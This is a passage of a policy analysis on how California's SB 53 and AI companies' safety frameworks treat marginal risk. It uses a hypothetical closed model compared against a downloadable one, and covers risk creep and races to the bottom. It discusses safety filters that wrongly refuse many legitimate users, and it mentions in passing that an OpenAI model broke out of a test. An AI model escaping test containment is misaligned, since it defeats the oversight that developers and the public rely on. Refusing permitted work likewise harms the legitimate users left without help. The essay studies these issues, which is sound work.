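The text of SB 53 offers a better answer. Courts apply tort law after an injury has occurred, but the act requires a developer to assess possible future incidents. In the weapons category, the incident must involve a frontier model "providing expert-level assistance". The developer therefore assumes that the attacker used the frontier model and assesses how much its help would matter in that attack. If Arden's model guided a beginner past the step at which most beginners fail, a reasonable person would call the contribution material, whatever else was available to download.

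Arden's reading would also undo part of the public-information exclusion. Delta's answers do not count as public information, but Delta's existence would remove the same risk from the definition for a different reason. The phrase "other than a foundation model" would then have almost no effect in weapons cases. In the faucet case, the California Supreme Court repeated the principle that courts read statutes to avoid surplus words.

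Arden could fairly reply that the definition requires the risk to be "material", and that the experts who advised the legislature recommended a focus on marginal risk. But marginal risk has to be measured against a baseline. The act specifies what a developer may compare its model's information with only in the exclusion, which leaves out foundation models as a source for comparison.

The causation argument is therefore a weak reason to leave weapons help out of a risk assessment. It would be stronger in a lawsuit after an attack. The act does not rule out such a lawsuit, since its duties are in addition to those under other laws. Even if Arden is right that it owes a victim nothing, it could still have been wrong to tell the public that its model posed no catastrophic risk.

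### Harm in combination with other software

The act separately excludes harm caused by a frontier model in combination with other software, but only if the frontier model did not materially contribute to the harm. Delta is software, so an attacker who used both models would have combined them, and Arden might claim that the harm falls outside the act.

The exclusion would apply if Arden's model had helped only incidentally. Suppose the attacker got all the laboratory guidance from Delta and used Arden's model to translate an email to an equipment supplier. The translation may have helped, but few people would say it contributed materially to a weapon. If the attacker instead asked Arden's model to check Delta's instructions, and the model corrected a mistake that would have ruined the batch, the contribution would be material and the exclusion would not apply.

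The main definition leads to the same results because it already requires a material contribution. Arden could argue that the exclusion is therefore redundant unless "materially contribute" means something more demanding there, such as a contribution that no other software could have made. But courts usually give a phrase the same meaning throughout a definition, and the exclusion may serve only to confirm that a developer is not responsible for everything a larger system does merely because its model is one component.

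The exclusion covers only harm from models that were actually combined. It does not help Arden if the attacker used Arden's model alone but could have used Delta instead. Attackers who do combine models may do so because the models have different strengths. Williams and colleagues think a second dangerous model would probably give an attacker some extra benefit, since models with complementary strengths can enable more harm together than either could alone. If so, the exclusion will tend not to apply to the most dangerous combinations.

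### Thresholds that companies set for themselves

Arden can use the comparison with Delta much more easily when setting its risk thresholds. The act leaves large developers to define their own thresholds, and does not specify where to set them or what to compare the model with. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the bill simply requires developers to explain "whether and how" they assess, mitigate and manage these risks.

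Arden could therefore publish a framework in which a model reaches the weapons threshold only if it helps beginners substantially more than the best open-weight model does. With 15 successes against Delta's 14, Arden's new model would stay below the threshold, so the framework would not require the safeguards that apply above it. According to Williams and colleagues, at least six of the 13 organizations with published safety frameworks as of October 2025 already referred, explicitly or implicitly, to risk relative to competitors' models.

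The Attorney General could object that Arden's threshold measures the wrong thing. The act concerns capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, and the definition of that risk does not let Arden subtract what Delta can do. A framework based only on the difference between the two models might not be a "compliant document", and Arden could be penalized for failing to publish one. Arden would reply that the act requires it to describe its approach but does not prescribe one. The question is open, but Arden probably has the better argument, given the committee's explanation and the lack of any standard in the text.

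Arden could avoid most of the danger by reporting both comparisons. It would say that test participants had 15 successes with its model, compared with five using a library and search engine and 14 using Delta, and that it had used the comparison with Delta to decide which safeguards to apply. The public and the state would then know the full risk, and Delta would affect only Arden's choice of safeguards.

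### What constrains a company that uses this baseline

Once Arden publishes its framework, it has to follow it. If the framework promises a comparison with the best open-weight model, Arden must find out which model that is and test it. This is easier than testing a closed rival because Arden can download Delta, remove its safeguards and give it the same tests as its own model. Williams and colleagues point out that a company judging a competitor's model may have to rely on the competitor's public statements, which can be incomplete or exaggerated. If Arden relied on such statements about Delta while claiming to have tested it, it would risk breaching both its framework and the ban on materially false or misleading statements.

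That ban also affects how Arden words its conclusions. On its figures, Arden could truthfully say "our model gives beginners little more help than models they can already download", but the broader claim that "our model poses no catastrophic risk" might be false. Arden could also more easily claim the act's exception for reasonable statements made in good faith if it explained its comparison next to its conclusion.

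Suppose, though, that Arden had published a stricter framework a year earlier. It compared models with a library and search engine, and set the threshold at eight extra successes per 100. The new model adds ten, so it crosses the threshold. Arden then revises the framework to compare the model with Delta instead, and the model no longer crosses the threshold.

This is a material change, so Arden must publish the new framework and a justification within 30 days, but it does not need anyone's approval. The act does not define an adequate justification. A statement that Delta was already available without effective safeguards might be enough. The 30 days could also allow Arden to release the model before publishing the change. But a transparency report summarizing its risk assessments and their results is due by the time of release, so Arden would struggle to hide the new comparison for long.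 The act also does not specify whether a change can take effect before it is published. If it cannot, releasing the model before publication would breach the older, stricter framework.

A company may redact what it publishes where necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. Arden could legitimately withhold some of its results, since a report naming the downloadable model that best helps beginners make a virus would be useful to an attacker. Arden would have to describe the kind of material it removed and explain why, as far as the reason for secrecy allowed, and keep the unredacted version for five years.

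Williams and colleagues warn that a company may face a particularly strong case for liability if it recognizes a risk, introduces safeguards, and then weakens them because of a competitor. The company would struggle to argue that the harm was unforeseeable after describing it in its own documents. If someone used Arden's model in an attack, the old threshold and the justification for abandoning it would be obvious evidence for the victims.

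The act's own penalties are modest. They apply only to large frontier developers, and the maximum of $1 million per violation is at most 0.2 percent of such a company's annual revenue. A smaller frontier developer that made a false statement about catastrophic risk would break the act without facing this fine.

The Attorney General would also need to learn of the breach. Outsiders may have no way to tell whether Arden tested Delta, but its employees would know. *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by the legal research organization LawAI, concludes that the law protects any employee who reports to the authorities, with reasonable cause, that a company made misleading statements, did not follow its framework, or failed to publish a justification for changing it. Outside evaluators hired to run such a comparison do not have the same protection.

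## The case for judging closed models against released ones

Comparing closed models with released ones may be a poor way to judge danger, even though the law permits it. Defenders of the comparison argue that a decision about a model should depend on how much the decision would change the harm. If an attacker can already get the same help elsewhere, a company that withholds it protects few people and inconveniences many. Researchers first developed this reasoning to assess open-weight models, and AI companies later applied it to their own closed ones.

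### A framework for measuring the risk of open models

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) argued in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* that most warnings about open-weight models failed to compare the models' risks with those that already existed. The 25 authors came from universities, nonprofits and companies, including Meta, which releases open models, and Hugging Face, which hosts them. In one of their examples, on biological weapons, another team had shown that open language models could give accurate information about pathogens that could cause a pandemic. But the same information was already on the internet, so the result did not show how much danger the models had added.

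Kapoor and colleagues focused on deliberate misuse, with closed models or older technologies such as web search as the baseline. They proposed six steps for assessing an open model's marginal risk:

1. Identify the threat. The analyst names the attack, the likely attackers and their resources, since an untrained individual who wants to grow a virus poses a different problem from a state laboratory.
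2. Describe the existing risk. How often would such a person succeed if there were no open-weight models?
3. Describe the existing defenses, both technical and legal. For biological weapons, these include the checks that some DNA suppliers run on orders.
4. Present evidence of marginal risk. A model that repeats an encyclopedia adds almost nothing, and neither does one whose help leads only to attacks that existing defenses would stop.
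5. Consider how easily society could defend itself against the added risk. Open models may contribute to the new defenses.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions, such as how fast models will improve or how cheap they will become to run.

The researchers checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found six incomplete, including the one on biological weapons. They concluded that none of the six showed on its own that open models had increased the risk, not that the studies were wrong.

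The framework does not always favor open models. In a preliminary analysis, the researchers judged that open models added little to the risk of attackers finding software flaws automatically, because attackers had long had tools for this and defenders could use the models too. They reached the opposite conclusion about sexual images of real people made without consent, because open models had made such images much easier for non-experts to produce and good defenses were hard to find.

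Kapoor and colleagues cited two studies from 2024 in which language models gave people no significant advantage over the internet in finding the information needed for a biological attack. Those studies tested models far weaker than today's, and the researchers expected the risk to change as models improved, so anyone who applies the six steps now needs new measurements. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledged that their framework cannot settle whether to release a model, because it does not weigh the benefits against the risks and cannot cover dangers that nobody has thought of yet.

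### Applying the same test to closed models

An earlier policy brief by several of the same researchers recommended measuring the risk of open models against closed models or older technologies, according to *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024). The same reasoning supports measuring closed models against open ones. Once people have Delta on their computers, it is an existing technology, like a search engine, and assessors can compare Arden's closed model with it. Kapoor and colleagues allowed for other baselines, including hypothetical ones, but did not argue that the developer of a closed model could relax its safeguards because of an open one. That claim needs a separate argument comparing the safeguards' drawbacks with the harm they prevent.

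Safety filters mostly burden people who mean no harm. Suppose Arden's users ask a million questions about microbiology each month, 20 of them from people planning an attack. A filter that catches 95 percent of the dangerous questions and wrongly blocks 1 percent of the others would stop 19 dangerous questions and refuse about 10,000 legitimate ones. The people it refuses might be vaccine researchers, nurses or students. Kapoor and colleagues note that the safety measures on closed models can complicate some research or make it impossible. They cite a team that simulated human behavior, including toxic speech, and needed models without safety filters because most closed models would have suppressed the results.

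Safeguards also use computing power. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI's newest monitoring adds roughly 20 percent to the computing needed. This shows that close monitoring can require a lot of computing power, but OpenAI introduced this system after one of its models broke out of a test, so the figure does not measure what a weapons filter would need.

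What the safeguards prevent depends on what attackers do when Arden's model refuses them. In the made-up trial, 15 of 100 beginners succeeded with Arden's model, 14 with Delta and five with a library and a search engine. Suppose Arden's safeguards block all 100 of a group of would-be attackers with the same abilities. A share *s* of them switch to Delta, and the rest fall back on the library and search engine. The number who still succeed is:

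14*s* + 5(1 − *s*) = 5 + 9*s*

Without the safeguards, 15 would have succeeded, so the safeguards prevent 15 − (5 + 9*s*), or 10 − 9*s*, successes. They prevent ten if nobody switches, 5.5 if half switch, and one if everyone switches. The burden on legitimate users is the same in all three cases. The argument for relaxing the safeguards therefore holds only if *s* is close to 1, and *s* depends on whether attackers know about Delta and can run it.

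Safeguards that sometimes fail prevent even less. If Arden's safeguards stopped only 80 percent of attackers, each of these figures would fall by a fifth. Kapoor and colleagues warn against assuming that closed models are inherently safer, since users can get around their safeguards too.

Even a small share of successes can mean many deaths. If every success led to an attack that killed 1,000 people, preventing one success per 100 attempts would save an average of ten lives per attempt. That might justify refusing ten thousand questions a month. A defender of the comparison therefore has to show that the remaining benefit is small in absolute terms, not just that Delta has removed most of it.

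The best reply is that the same money and effort could do more good elsewhere. Kapoor and colleagues suggest that access to information may not be the main obstacle to a biological attack, and that stronger measures may be possible at later stages. A supplier that refuses to make dangerous DNA stops a customer whether they used Delta or Arden's model. A company can pay for a filter and also support screening by suppliers, so this isn't a reason for Arden to drop its filter. But it is a good reason not to spend heavily on making the filter slightly better.

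Arden could also reduce the burden without removing the safeguards. Anthropic, for example, exempts some trusted users from its filters. A university laboratory can probably qualify, but a student or independent researcher may find it harder.

Arden could also restore safeguards it had relaxed, though it could not take back answers it had already given. Nobody can recall a model's weights after release. The comparison is therefore less dangerous when used to justify relaxing a closed model's safeguards than when used to justify releasing another open model.

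### Precedents in other fields

Williams and colleagues criticize comparisons with competitors but found some precedent for them in biosecurity research. If several laboratories already work with a virus, one more may add relatively little risk, whereas a laboratory that creates a new pathogen adds a new danger. A similar principle in European transport regulation, known by the French initials GAMAB, requires a new system to be at least as safe as the best existing ones.

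Both precedents support the comparison less than they seem to. Biosecurity laboratories are strictly regulated, so a newcomer joins a group that already meets a safety standard. GAMAB compares a new train with the state of the art, not with the least safe train in service. Comparing Arden's model with an open-weight model whose safeguards anyone can remove is more like comparing a new train with the least safe one. Williams and colleagues say it is hard to imagine an airline persuading a regulator to let it lower its safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths.

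The comparison is much more convincing for deciding how carefully to guard a model's weights against theft. A thief who could download equally capable weights for free would gain little by stealing Arden's. According to Williams and colleagues, the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI appears to let companies use open models as a baseline when setting security measures. They find it less clear whether companies may do the same when choosing safeguards against misuse.

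### Six companies' provisions in 2025

Williams and colleagues found comparisons with competitors in six safety frameworks. The frameworks use different baselines, and the comparison affects a different decision in each.

| Company | What the company compares its model with | What the comparison can change |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | A world without "this particular model" | Whether the model reaches the critical threshold |
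| Amazon | "Publicly available research or existing tools, such as internet search" | Whether the model reaches the weapons threshold |
| Microsoft | Available tools and information, including open-weight models | The final judgment of how dangerous the model's capabilities are |
| Google DeepMind | Publicly available models with weaker security | How strongly the company protects the model's weights |
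| OpenAI | Another developer's highly capable model without comparable safeguards | The safeguards the company requires |
| Anthropic | Another developer's model that has passed, or soon will pass, a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards | The safeguards the company requires |

Meta's test is the easiest for a model like Arden's to pass. Its thresholds depend on whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario. A model reaches the critical threshold only if the scenario would not occur without that model, which is close to the but-for test in tort law. Arden could therefore cite Delta as a reason its model does not reach the threshold, and Delta's developer could cite Arden's model in the same way. Williams and colleagues could not tell how Meta applies the test in practice.

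Amazon asks whether a model gives material uplift beyond existing tools. Its only example of a tool is internet search, but a downloadable model is also an existing tool in the ordinary sense. Whether a model like Arden's reaches the threshold could therefore depend entirely on whether Amazon counts downloadable models as existing tools.

Microsoft avoids this ambiguity by naming open-weight models. But the comparison is one part of its assessment, which also covers possible safeguards and conditions in society. If Arden's model had only a small advantage over Delta, that would count in its favor but wouldn't automatically put it below the threshold.

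Google DeepMind applies the comparison to security, where it makes the most sense. In February 2025, the company went further and wrote that its adoption of the framework's protocols might depend on whether other organizations adopted similar ones. It removed that sentence in September but kept a more general statement that some safeguards have much less social value unless the whole industry adopts them.

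### The conditions in OpenAI's and Anthropic's clauses

The comparison has a different role in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's voluntary policy on severe risks. OpenAI put its clause on marginal risk in the chapter on safeguards, after the chapter on measuring capabilities, so another company's release can change what OpenAI does about a dangerous model but not whether the model counts as dangerous. The clause applies only if the other company's model has reached High or Critical, the framework's two upper levels of capability. When OpenAI announced the clause in April 2025, it said it would first "rigorously confirm" that the risk landscape had changed. It would also have to acknowledge the adjustment publicly, judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

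Even with these conditions, the clause drew criticism as soon as OpenAI published it (Fortune, 2025). The last condition, which OpenAI says it included to avoid a race to the bottom, requires little when the other model is open-weight. Anyone can remove Delta's safeguards, so almost any filter on a closed model would be more protective. Most of the protection therefore has to come from the promise not to increase overall risk. To apply that promise to the numbers above, OpenAI would have to estimate *s*, and the framework does not describe how.

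Anthropic's clause had fewer conditions. Its May 2025 policy allowed it to lower its safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, a capability threshold without equivalent protection and in a way that posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic reasoned that the additional risk from its own models would then be small. It promised to acknowledge the overall risk from AI, including from its own models, and to press the US government to act, but not to stay more protective than the other developer. The company's first policy, from 2023, had mentioned loosening its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency" and only after consulting governments.

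Neither company gave commercial pressure as a reason, but Williams and colleagues think it may be one, because safeguards cost money and take time. They add that a reputation for safety can attract customers and staff, so keeping safeguards does not necessarily put a company at a commercial disadvantage.

### How the frameworks changed in 2026

Anthropic has since removed its clause. It replaced the whole policy in February 2026, and the current version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), took effect on July 8. Earlier versions committed the company to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and it does not commit Anthropic to meeting the industry-wide recommendations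 on its own. Anthropic justifies the change with a version of the marginal-risk argument. It argues that if careful developers paused while others continued without strong protections, the least careful would set the pace and the world could become less safe.

For weapons, the new policy is stricter than this reasoning might suggest. Anthropic says it will maintain or improve its existing protections against helping people with basic technical training make known chemical and biological weapons. This commitment is part of its own plan, so it does not depend on what competitors do. The threshold for new kinds of weapon concerns work that would otherwise require recruiting one of a few leading specialists. According to a footnote, "otherwise" could mean a world with only the best AI models of 2023, a baseline that later releases, open or closed, do not change.

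Anthropic can still use marginal risk to justify going ahead with a model. But if it judges that the industry's total risk is high and relies partly on a comparison with other developers, it must explain in its published risk report how its models and safeguards compare with theirs and how the comparison affected its decision. It must also describe the benefits of continuing and what it has done to encourage regulation. If the comparison plays a major role, the board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report, not only the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy. Anthropic also promises to acknowledge when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if the model adds little to the total.

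Comparisons with competitors can also make Anthropic's safeguards stronger. If Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with a highly capable model can make a strong case for that model's safety, it commits to match or exceed their overall reduction in risk, and to delay its own models until it can. "Highly capable" roughly means able to automate AI research, so this commitment is not specific to weapons.

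OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* on May 28, 2026, to meet the requirements of SB 53 and European law. In the announcement, OpenAI (2026) said the older Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks. The newer document does not contain the clause about competitors. Its second weapons tier covers models that give beginners meaningfully more help in creating known biological or chemical threats than they would get from unlimited access to the tools available in 2021.

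No open-weight model in 2021 could have coached a beginner through difficult laboratory work. OpenAI's framework for complying with California's law therefore uses a baseline that excludes today's released models, although the act did not require that baseline. If OpenAI tested Arden's model this way, it would find an uplift of about ten successes per 100, and Delta's existence would not reduce that figure.

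The other clause could still affect OpenAI's safeguards. Under the newer framework, OpenAI may deploy a model only if it judges the remaining risk acceptable after weighing all the evidence, which can include market analyses and lessons from other deployed models. OpenAI might compare its model with a released one at that stage. But the comparison could not move the model out of the second tier, and OpenAI would have to document why it considered the remaining risk acceptable.

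OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). It was still applying the existing framework on September 1. At the end of that month, OpenAI described a framework for structured safety arguments as work in progress in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. The rewrite could keep, change or remove the clause about competitors.

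Shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic explained that its Frontier Compliance Framework covers the act's requirements, while its *Responsible Scaling Policy* remains voluntary. The act requires a company to follow its published framework, but that duty does not necessarily extend to promises about marginal risk in a separate voluntary policy, which limits what California can enforce. The act's ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk would still apply.

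The Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon provisions described above date from October 2025 or earlier, and the companies may have revised them since.

### Whether any company has used its clause

No company is known to have publicly lowered its safeguards by invoking one of these provisions. OpenAI promised to announce any such adjustment, so its silence is some evidence that it has not made one. Its most prominent decision in 2026 was to classify its Astra model, in *Path to Astra*, as the first to reach its Critical level for cybersecurity, which it said required stronger safeguards. That decision was about hacking, so it does not show how OpenAI would respond to an open-weight model that helped people make weapons.

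Anthropic comes closest to an example, because it gave up its commitment to pause partly out of concern that other developers might not pause too. But this changed what it promised about future models, and it kept its existing protections against weapons. Anthropic also says that the situation it fears, in which one developer pauses while others carry on without strong safeguards, has "not yet arisen".

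It is harder to know about Meta, Amazon and Microsoft because they make the comparison while deciding how dangerous a model is. A model that stays below the threshold because of Delta never receives the stronger safeguards, so the company has nothing to lower or announce. The risk assessment summaries that SB 53 requires might give the conclusion without the baseline behind it.

Developers have been more explicit about using comparisons with earlier open models when releasing weights, as OpenAI was with gpt-oss and Reflection was with Beam. They used those comparisons to support publishing new models, not to support weakening the safeguards on closed ones.

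### Why a law that ignores released models could misjudge added risk

The experts who advised California's legislature wanted policymakers to focus on marginal risk. A baseline that excludes released models instead measures how much a model would add if nobody had published Delta. That may be worth knowing, but Arden cannot undo Delta's release by restricting its own model. An assessment meant to guide a decision should describe the results of the choices still available.

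Ignoring released models also makes a risk threshold less informative. Arden's current model crosses a threshold of eight extra successes per 100 over a library and search engine, and a next model that enabled 40 successes would cross it too. Measured against Delta, the current model adds one success and the next would add 26. A regulator who knew only that both had crossed the threshold could not tell that the next model would greatly increase the danger to the public while the current one hardly changes it. As released models improve, nearly every new closed model will cross such a threshold, and crossing it will no longer be a useful warning.

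Measuring each model against a library can also count the same danger several times. If five companies each released a closed model as capable as Arden's current one, each would report ten additional successes per 100, for a total of 50. But if attackers gained nothing by combining the models, only 15 in 100 would succeed, ten more than with a library. With Delta already available, the five closed models together would add only one success per 100.

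This could mislead the state about where the danger is. Delta may fall below SB 53's computing threshold, as Beam very probably does. Arden would then have to assess and report how much its model helps with weapons, but nobody would have to report on Delta, which gives almost the same help without monitoring. A legislator who relied on those reports might require stronger filters on closed models and do nothing about Delta. If attackers could easily switch, those filters would inconvenience many legitimate users and stop very few attacks. The mistake would do more harm if California adopted the minimum safety standards and emergency shutdown power that state agencies recommended in November 2026, because overestimating a useful model's added risk could then keep it off the market.

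## The objection that the baseline rises with each release

The argument for judging Arden's closed model against Delta assumes that Arden cannot change Delta's release. Critics reply that someone chose to release Delta, perhaps after comparing it with an earlier model in the same way. If each developer is allowed to add a little to the existing danger, a long series of releases can raise it to a total that no developer could have justified adding in a single release.

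### The argument and its arithmetic

The objection has four premises:

1. A developer judges a new model against the most dangerous model already available.
2. The developer may release the new model if it adds only a little danger.
3. After its release, the new model becomes part of the comparison for the next one.
4. Developers keep releasing models that add a little.

If all four are true, the total danger keeps rising even though every developer follows the rule.

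We can measure danger by the number of beginners who succeed in the made-up trial. With Delta, 14 in 100 succeeded. Suppose a rule lets each new open-weight model enable up to 10 percent more successes than the best one before it, and every developer uses the whole allowance. The next model then enables 15.4 successes per 100 on average, and the one after that 16.9. Ten releases, all within the rule, multiply the original level by 1.1^10, or about 2.6, to reach about 36 successes per 100.

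A fixed limit of 1.5 times Delta's level, or 21 successes per 100, would have stopped the series much earlier. The fourth release stays under it at 20.5, and the fifth passes it at 22.5. A smaller allowance postpones that moment but does not prevent it:

| Permitted increase per release | Level after ten releases (Delta = 1) | Successes per 100 after ten releases | First release above 1.5 times Delta's level |
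|---|---|---|---|
| 2 percent | 1.2 | 17 | 21st |
| 5 percent | 1.6 | 23 | 9th |
| 10 percent | 2.6 | 36 | 5th |
| 20 percent | 6.2 | 87 | 3rd |

An allowance of 10 percent is plausible. In *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025) give a 10 percent rise in a single measure, such as accuracy, as an example of an increase that evaluators could detect without calling significant. They would not punish a developer for finding such an increase, but would treat it as a reason for more testing and better safeguards. They also warn that using existing models as the baseline "could easily lead to an exponential growth in risk".

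A developer can also divide one large increase into several small ones. Suppose Delta's successor enables 20 successes per 100, which is 43 percent more than Delta and breaks the rule. If the developer first releases weaker versions that enable 15.4, 16.9 and 18.6, the full version is within 10 percent of the last of these. The developer could release all four in the same month. The blog post *marginal risk is bs* makes this criticism of marginal risk in general. It suggests that a limit on the rate of increase would be harder to evade, though its writer had not seen anyone propose one.

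Trials of ordinary size would not detect the individual steps anyway. With 100 beginners using each model, chance alone produces a gap of five or more successes about a third of the time. A developer would need roughly 10,000 beginners in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a real rise from 14 to 15.4 successes per 100. So a developer who treats "no significant difference" as "no increase" could approve every model in the series, even though a direct comparison of the last model with Delta would usually detect the whole rise from 14 to 36 with only 100 beginners per model. Raman and colleagues describe a stricter test, in which the upper end of the margin of error must stay below the threshold, and recommend a larger trial when it does not.

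The fourth premise is the easiest to dispute because it is a prediction. Some new models will add no danger, and defenses may improve as quickly as the models do. If suppliers' checks on DNA orders stopped 61 percent of the people who would otherwise succeed, the number of successes after ten releases would be 14 per 100, the same as at the start. For this reason, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, include society's ability to withstand harm in their risk thresholds. They add that open models can help defenders, but net risk falls only if defenses improve faster than attackers' abilities.

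This reply answers the objection by denying that the total has to rise. But a developer who compares a new model only with the previous one cannot know whether the reply is true, so somebody also has to measure the total.

### Risk creep

AI companies acknowledge this problem. The Frontier Model Forum's *Implementing Frontier AI Frameworks* describes "risk creep", in which several models each add too little risk to cross a threshold but the small increases compound. The Forum is an industry body whose members in 2025 included all six companies with provisions for comparing their models with competitors'. The open-weight developer Z.AI gives a similar warning in the framework it wrote with Tse and others at Concordia AI. That framework recommends lighter testing for releases well below the best closed models, but also periodic reviews of whether the cumulative trend calls for a different threshold.

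Risk creep is hard to notice from the companies' own reports. In the 10 percent example, the developers of the first and tenth models would report the same small increase, although successes had risen from 15 to 36 per 100. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* calls this a "shifting goalpost". As everything else improves, a new model's relative effect can stay constant or even shrink while its absolute abilities become dangerous enough to need a response from society.

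An outsider also cannot add up the increases, because developers measure them from different baselines. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), some developers compare a model with human performance or an earlier state of the world, and others with their own previous model or a competitor's. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, a review of companies' safety policies, found that developers do not consistently specify whether their baseline includes modern AI. If Arden reports one extra success over Delta and a competitor reports three over its own last model, the sum of four does not measure the increase over any single baseline.

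The number of developers also matters, though less than some critics suggest. *marginal risk is bs* calculates that if ten companies each add 1 percent in a month, the total rises by 10 percent. That is roughly right for dangers that accumulate, such as accidents at ten separate laboratories, but it applies to help with weapons only if each company builds on the others' latest release. Ten equally capable models released together mostly duplicate one another, so they might raise the total by only 1 percent.

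The post's author conceded a related point to a commenter, who had worked out an example about AI takeover. In the example, the chance of catastrophe was 86.4 percent with two reckless developers and 89.3 percent with three. The third developer added little only because the danger was already so high, so a low marginal figure can mean that the situation is very dangerous.

The calculations so far also rest on the generous assumption that every developer follows the rule. A developer who made no assessment could publish a model that enabled 30 successes per 100. The baseline would jump from 14 to 30 in a day, and a compliant developer could then go up to 33. The Frontier Model Forum warns that irresponsible actors could move the baseline for everyone in this way. Those actors might not be breaking the law, since a model like Delta can fall below SB 53's computing threshold.

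A release like this would not widen SB 53's public-information exclusion, because a foundation model cannot be the public source. But the draft Great American Artificial Intelligence Act covers only "assistance that is not publicly available", so the release could arguably remove the same assistance from the definition of catastrophic risk for every other model, however much it raised the baseline.

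### Rising capability and falling safeguards

People who object to a moving baseline often have in mind two processes that can happen independently. In one, released models become more capable, so people who download them can do more harm. In the other, companies weaken the safeguards on closed models, so attackers get help those models used to refuse.

Suppose Arden's safeguards stop 95 of every 100 attackers, and Arden weakens them until they stop only 81. The number who get through rises from five to 19, almost quadrupling, although the model is no more capable. If Arden's models also became 2.6 times as helpful over the same period, about ten times as many attackers would succeed with Arden's help.

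### When a closed model raises the baseline

If the baseline contains only open-weight models, Arden's closed models do not raise it. Delta, the best open-weight model, enables 14 successes per 100, so under the 10 percent rule Arden may offer a model that enables up to 15.4. That limit stays the same however many closed models Arden releases, and rises only when somebody releases a better open-weight model.

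Defenders of the comparison point out that Delta remains available whether or not it is counted. This answers the objection well for Arden's decision about a closed model, because that decision does not raise the baseline set by released models and so cannot start an endless series of increases. Arden may still be wrong about how many attackers would switch to Delta, but that is a separate error.

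Nobody can recall Delta, but the developer of its successor can still decide not to release the new model. Once released, that model will also be impossible to recall and will raise the baseline for the next developer. Raman and colleagues therefore reject justifying an open-weight release by comparing it with the developer's previous one, a practice they call "a slippery slope, and bad risk management policy".

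If the baseline instead includes any competitor's model, each closed release can raise it for the next developer. Suppose Corvin is a second large developer with a closed model. Arden releases a model that scores 15.4 successes per 100, Corvin compares its own model with Arden's and releases it at 16.9, and Arden responds with one at 18.6. After ten such releases, the rate is 36, although Delta is still the best model anyone can download. According to the Frontier Model Forum, Meta compares its models with existing tools that include "other frontier models", which could permit this. The companies could reverse such a rise by withdrawing their models, but a rise among open-weight models is permanent.

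Closed models can also raise the released baseline indirectly, if open-weight developers use them for comparison. Tse and colleagues recommend that open-weight developers compare new models with proprietary ones as well as with existing tools. If Arden uses the best open-weight model as its baseline and open-weight developers use Arden as theirs, progress on either side raises the other's baseline and so permits further progress there.

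But the two comparisons are not equivalent. Arden's safeguards block most attackers, so an open-weight model with the same abilities gives those attackers help they did not have before. Tse and colleagues accept this, and would treat an open-weight model as crossing a danger threshold at a lower level of capability than a closed one.

### A developer's own open release

Suppose Arden itself had published Delta. It could then say that its closed model adds only one success per 100 to what people can already download, and relax that model's safeguards because of a danger Arden had created.

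OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework does not let the company count its own releases toward the baseline. When its safety advisers judge whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, they may consider the baseline risk from other dangerous models, but only from "non-OpenAI deployments". The clause on marginal risk likewise applies only to a model from "another" developer. These limits exclude the open-weight models that OpenAI itself has released.

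Other companies' provisions are less carefully worded. According to the excerpts that Williams and colleagues collected, Microsoft considers "currently available open-weights models", and Google DeepMind may adjust its security in light of "other publicly available models". Neither phrase excludes the company's own releases, and both companies have published open-weight models.

Arden would be unlikely to give away a valuable model just to save money on filters. A company is more likely to release a model for commercial reasons and later benefit from the comparison. OpenAI's restriction does not completely solve this problem. If Arden and Corvin each publish an open-weight model, each can cite the other's as an excuse, even without coordinating.

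### Races to the bottom and boiling frogs

Williams and colleagues describe two ways in which comparisons with competitors could weaken safeguards. In a "race to the bottom", one company abandons its safeguards and the others quickly follow to avoid a commercial disadvantage, so the least responsible company sets the standard for the industry. In a "boiling frog" process, many companies each make a small reduction that seems reasonable on its own, and nobody notices their combined effect.

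A gradual increase in risk may be harder to correct than a sudden collapse, which would be visible and could provoke a public backlash against the companies. Williams and colleagues think a gradual increase is less likely to provoke an immediate backlash, although researchers or journalists might still notice the trend. They consider both processes plausible unless a regulator or some other body intervenes or tracks the total.

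OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than the other developer is a partial defense. Suppose Corvin's safeguards stop 80 of every 100 attackers, Arden's stop 95, and both companies have made the same promise. Arden could weaken its safeguards until they stopped 81, but Corvin could not then weaken its own, because Arden's would still be stronger. The decline would end just above the level of the weakest company. Without the promise, each company could keep going slightly below the other.

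But the promise only limits companies that follow another in weakening their safeguards, not the company that weakens them first. If a third company's safeguards stopped only 20 attackers in 100, Arden and Corvin could both weaken theirs until they stopped only 21, and they could go further if they were compared with Delta.

OpenAI must also judge that the change does not "meaningfully" increase the overall risk. This condition is stronger because it concerns total risk, but it has the same weakness as the 10 percent rule if OpenAI applies it to each change separately. Williams and colleagues point out that a company would first have to define a meaningful increase. OpenAI would also have to announce each adjustment, which would at least let outsiders track how many it makes.

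The promise therefore answers part of the objection about falling safeguards, as long as OpenAI keeps it in the framework, which the company is now rewriting. It does not address rising capability, because a company can keep its filters stronger than everyone else's while each new open-weight model helps beginners more than the last.

### Whether a dangerous release can be worth its costs

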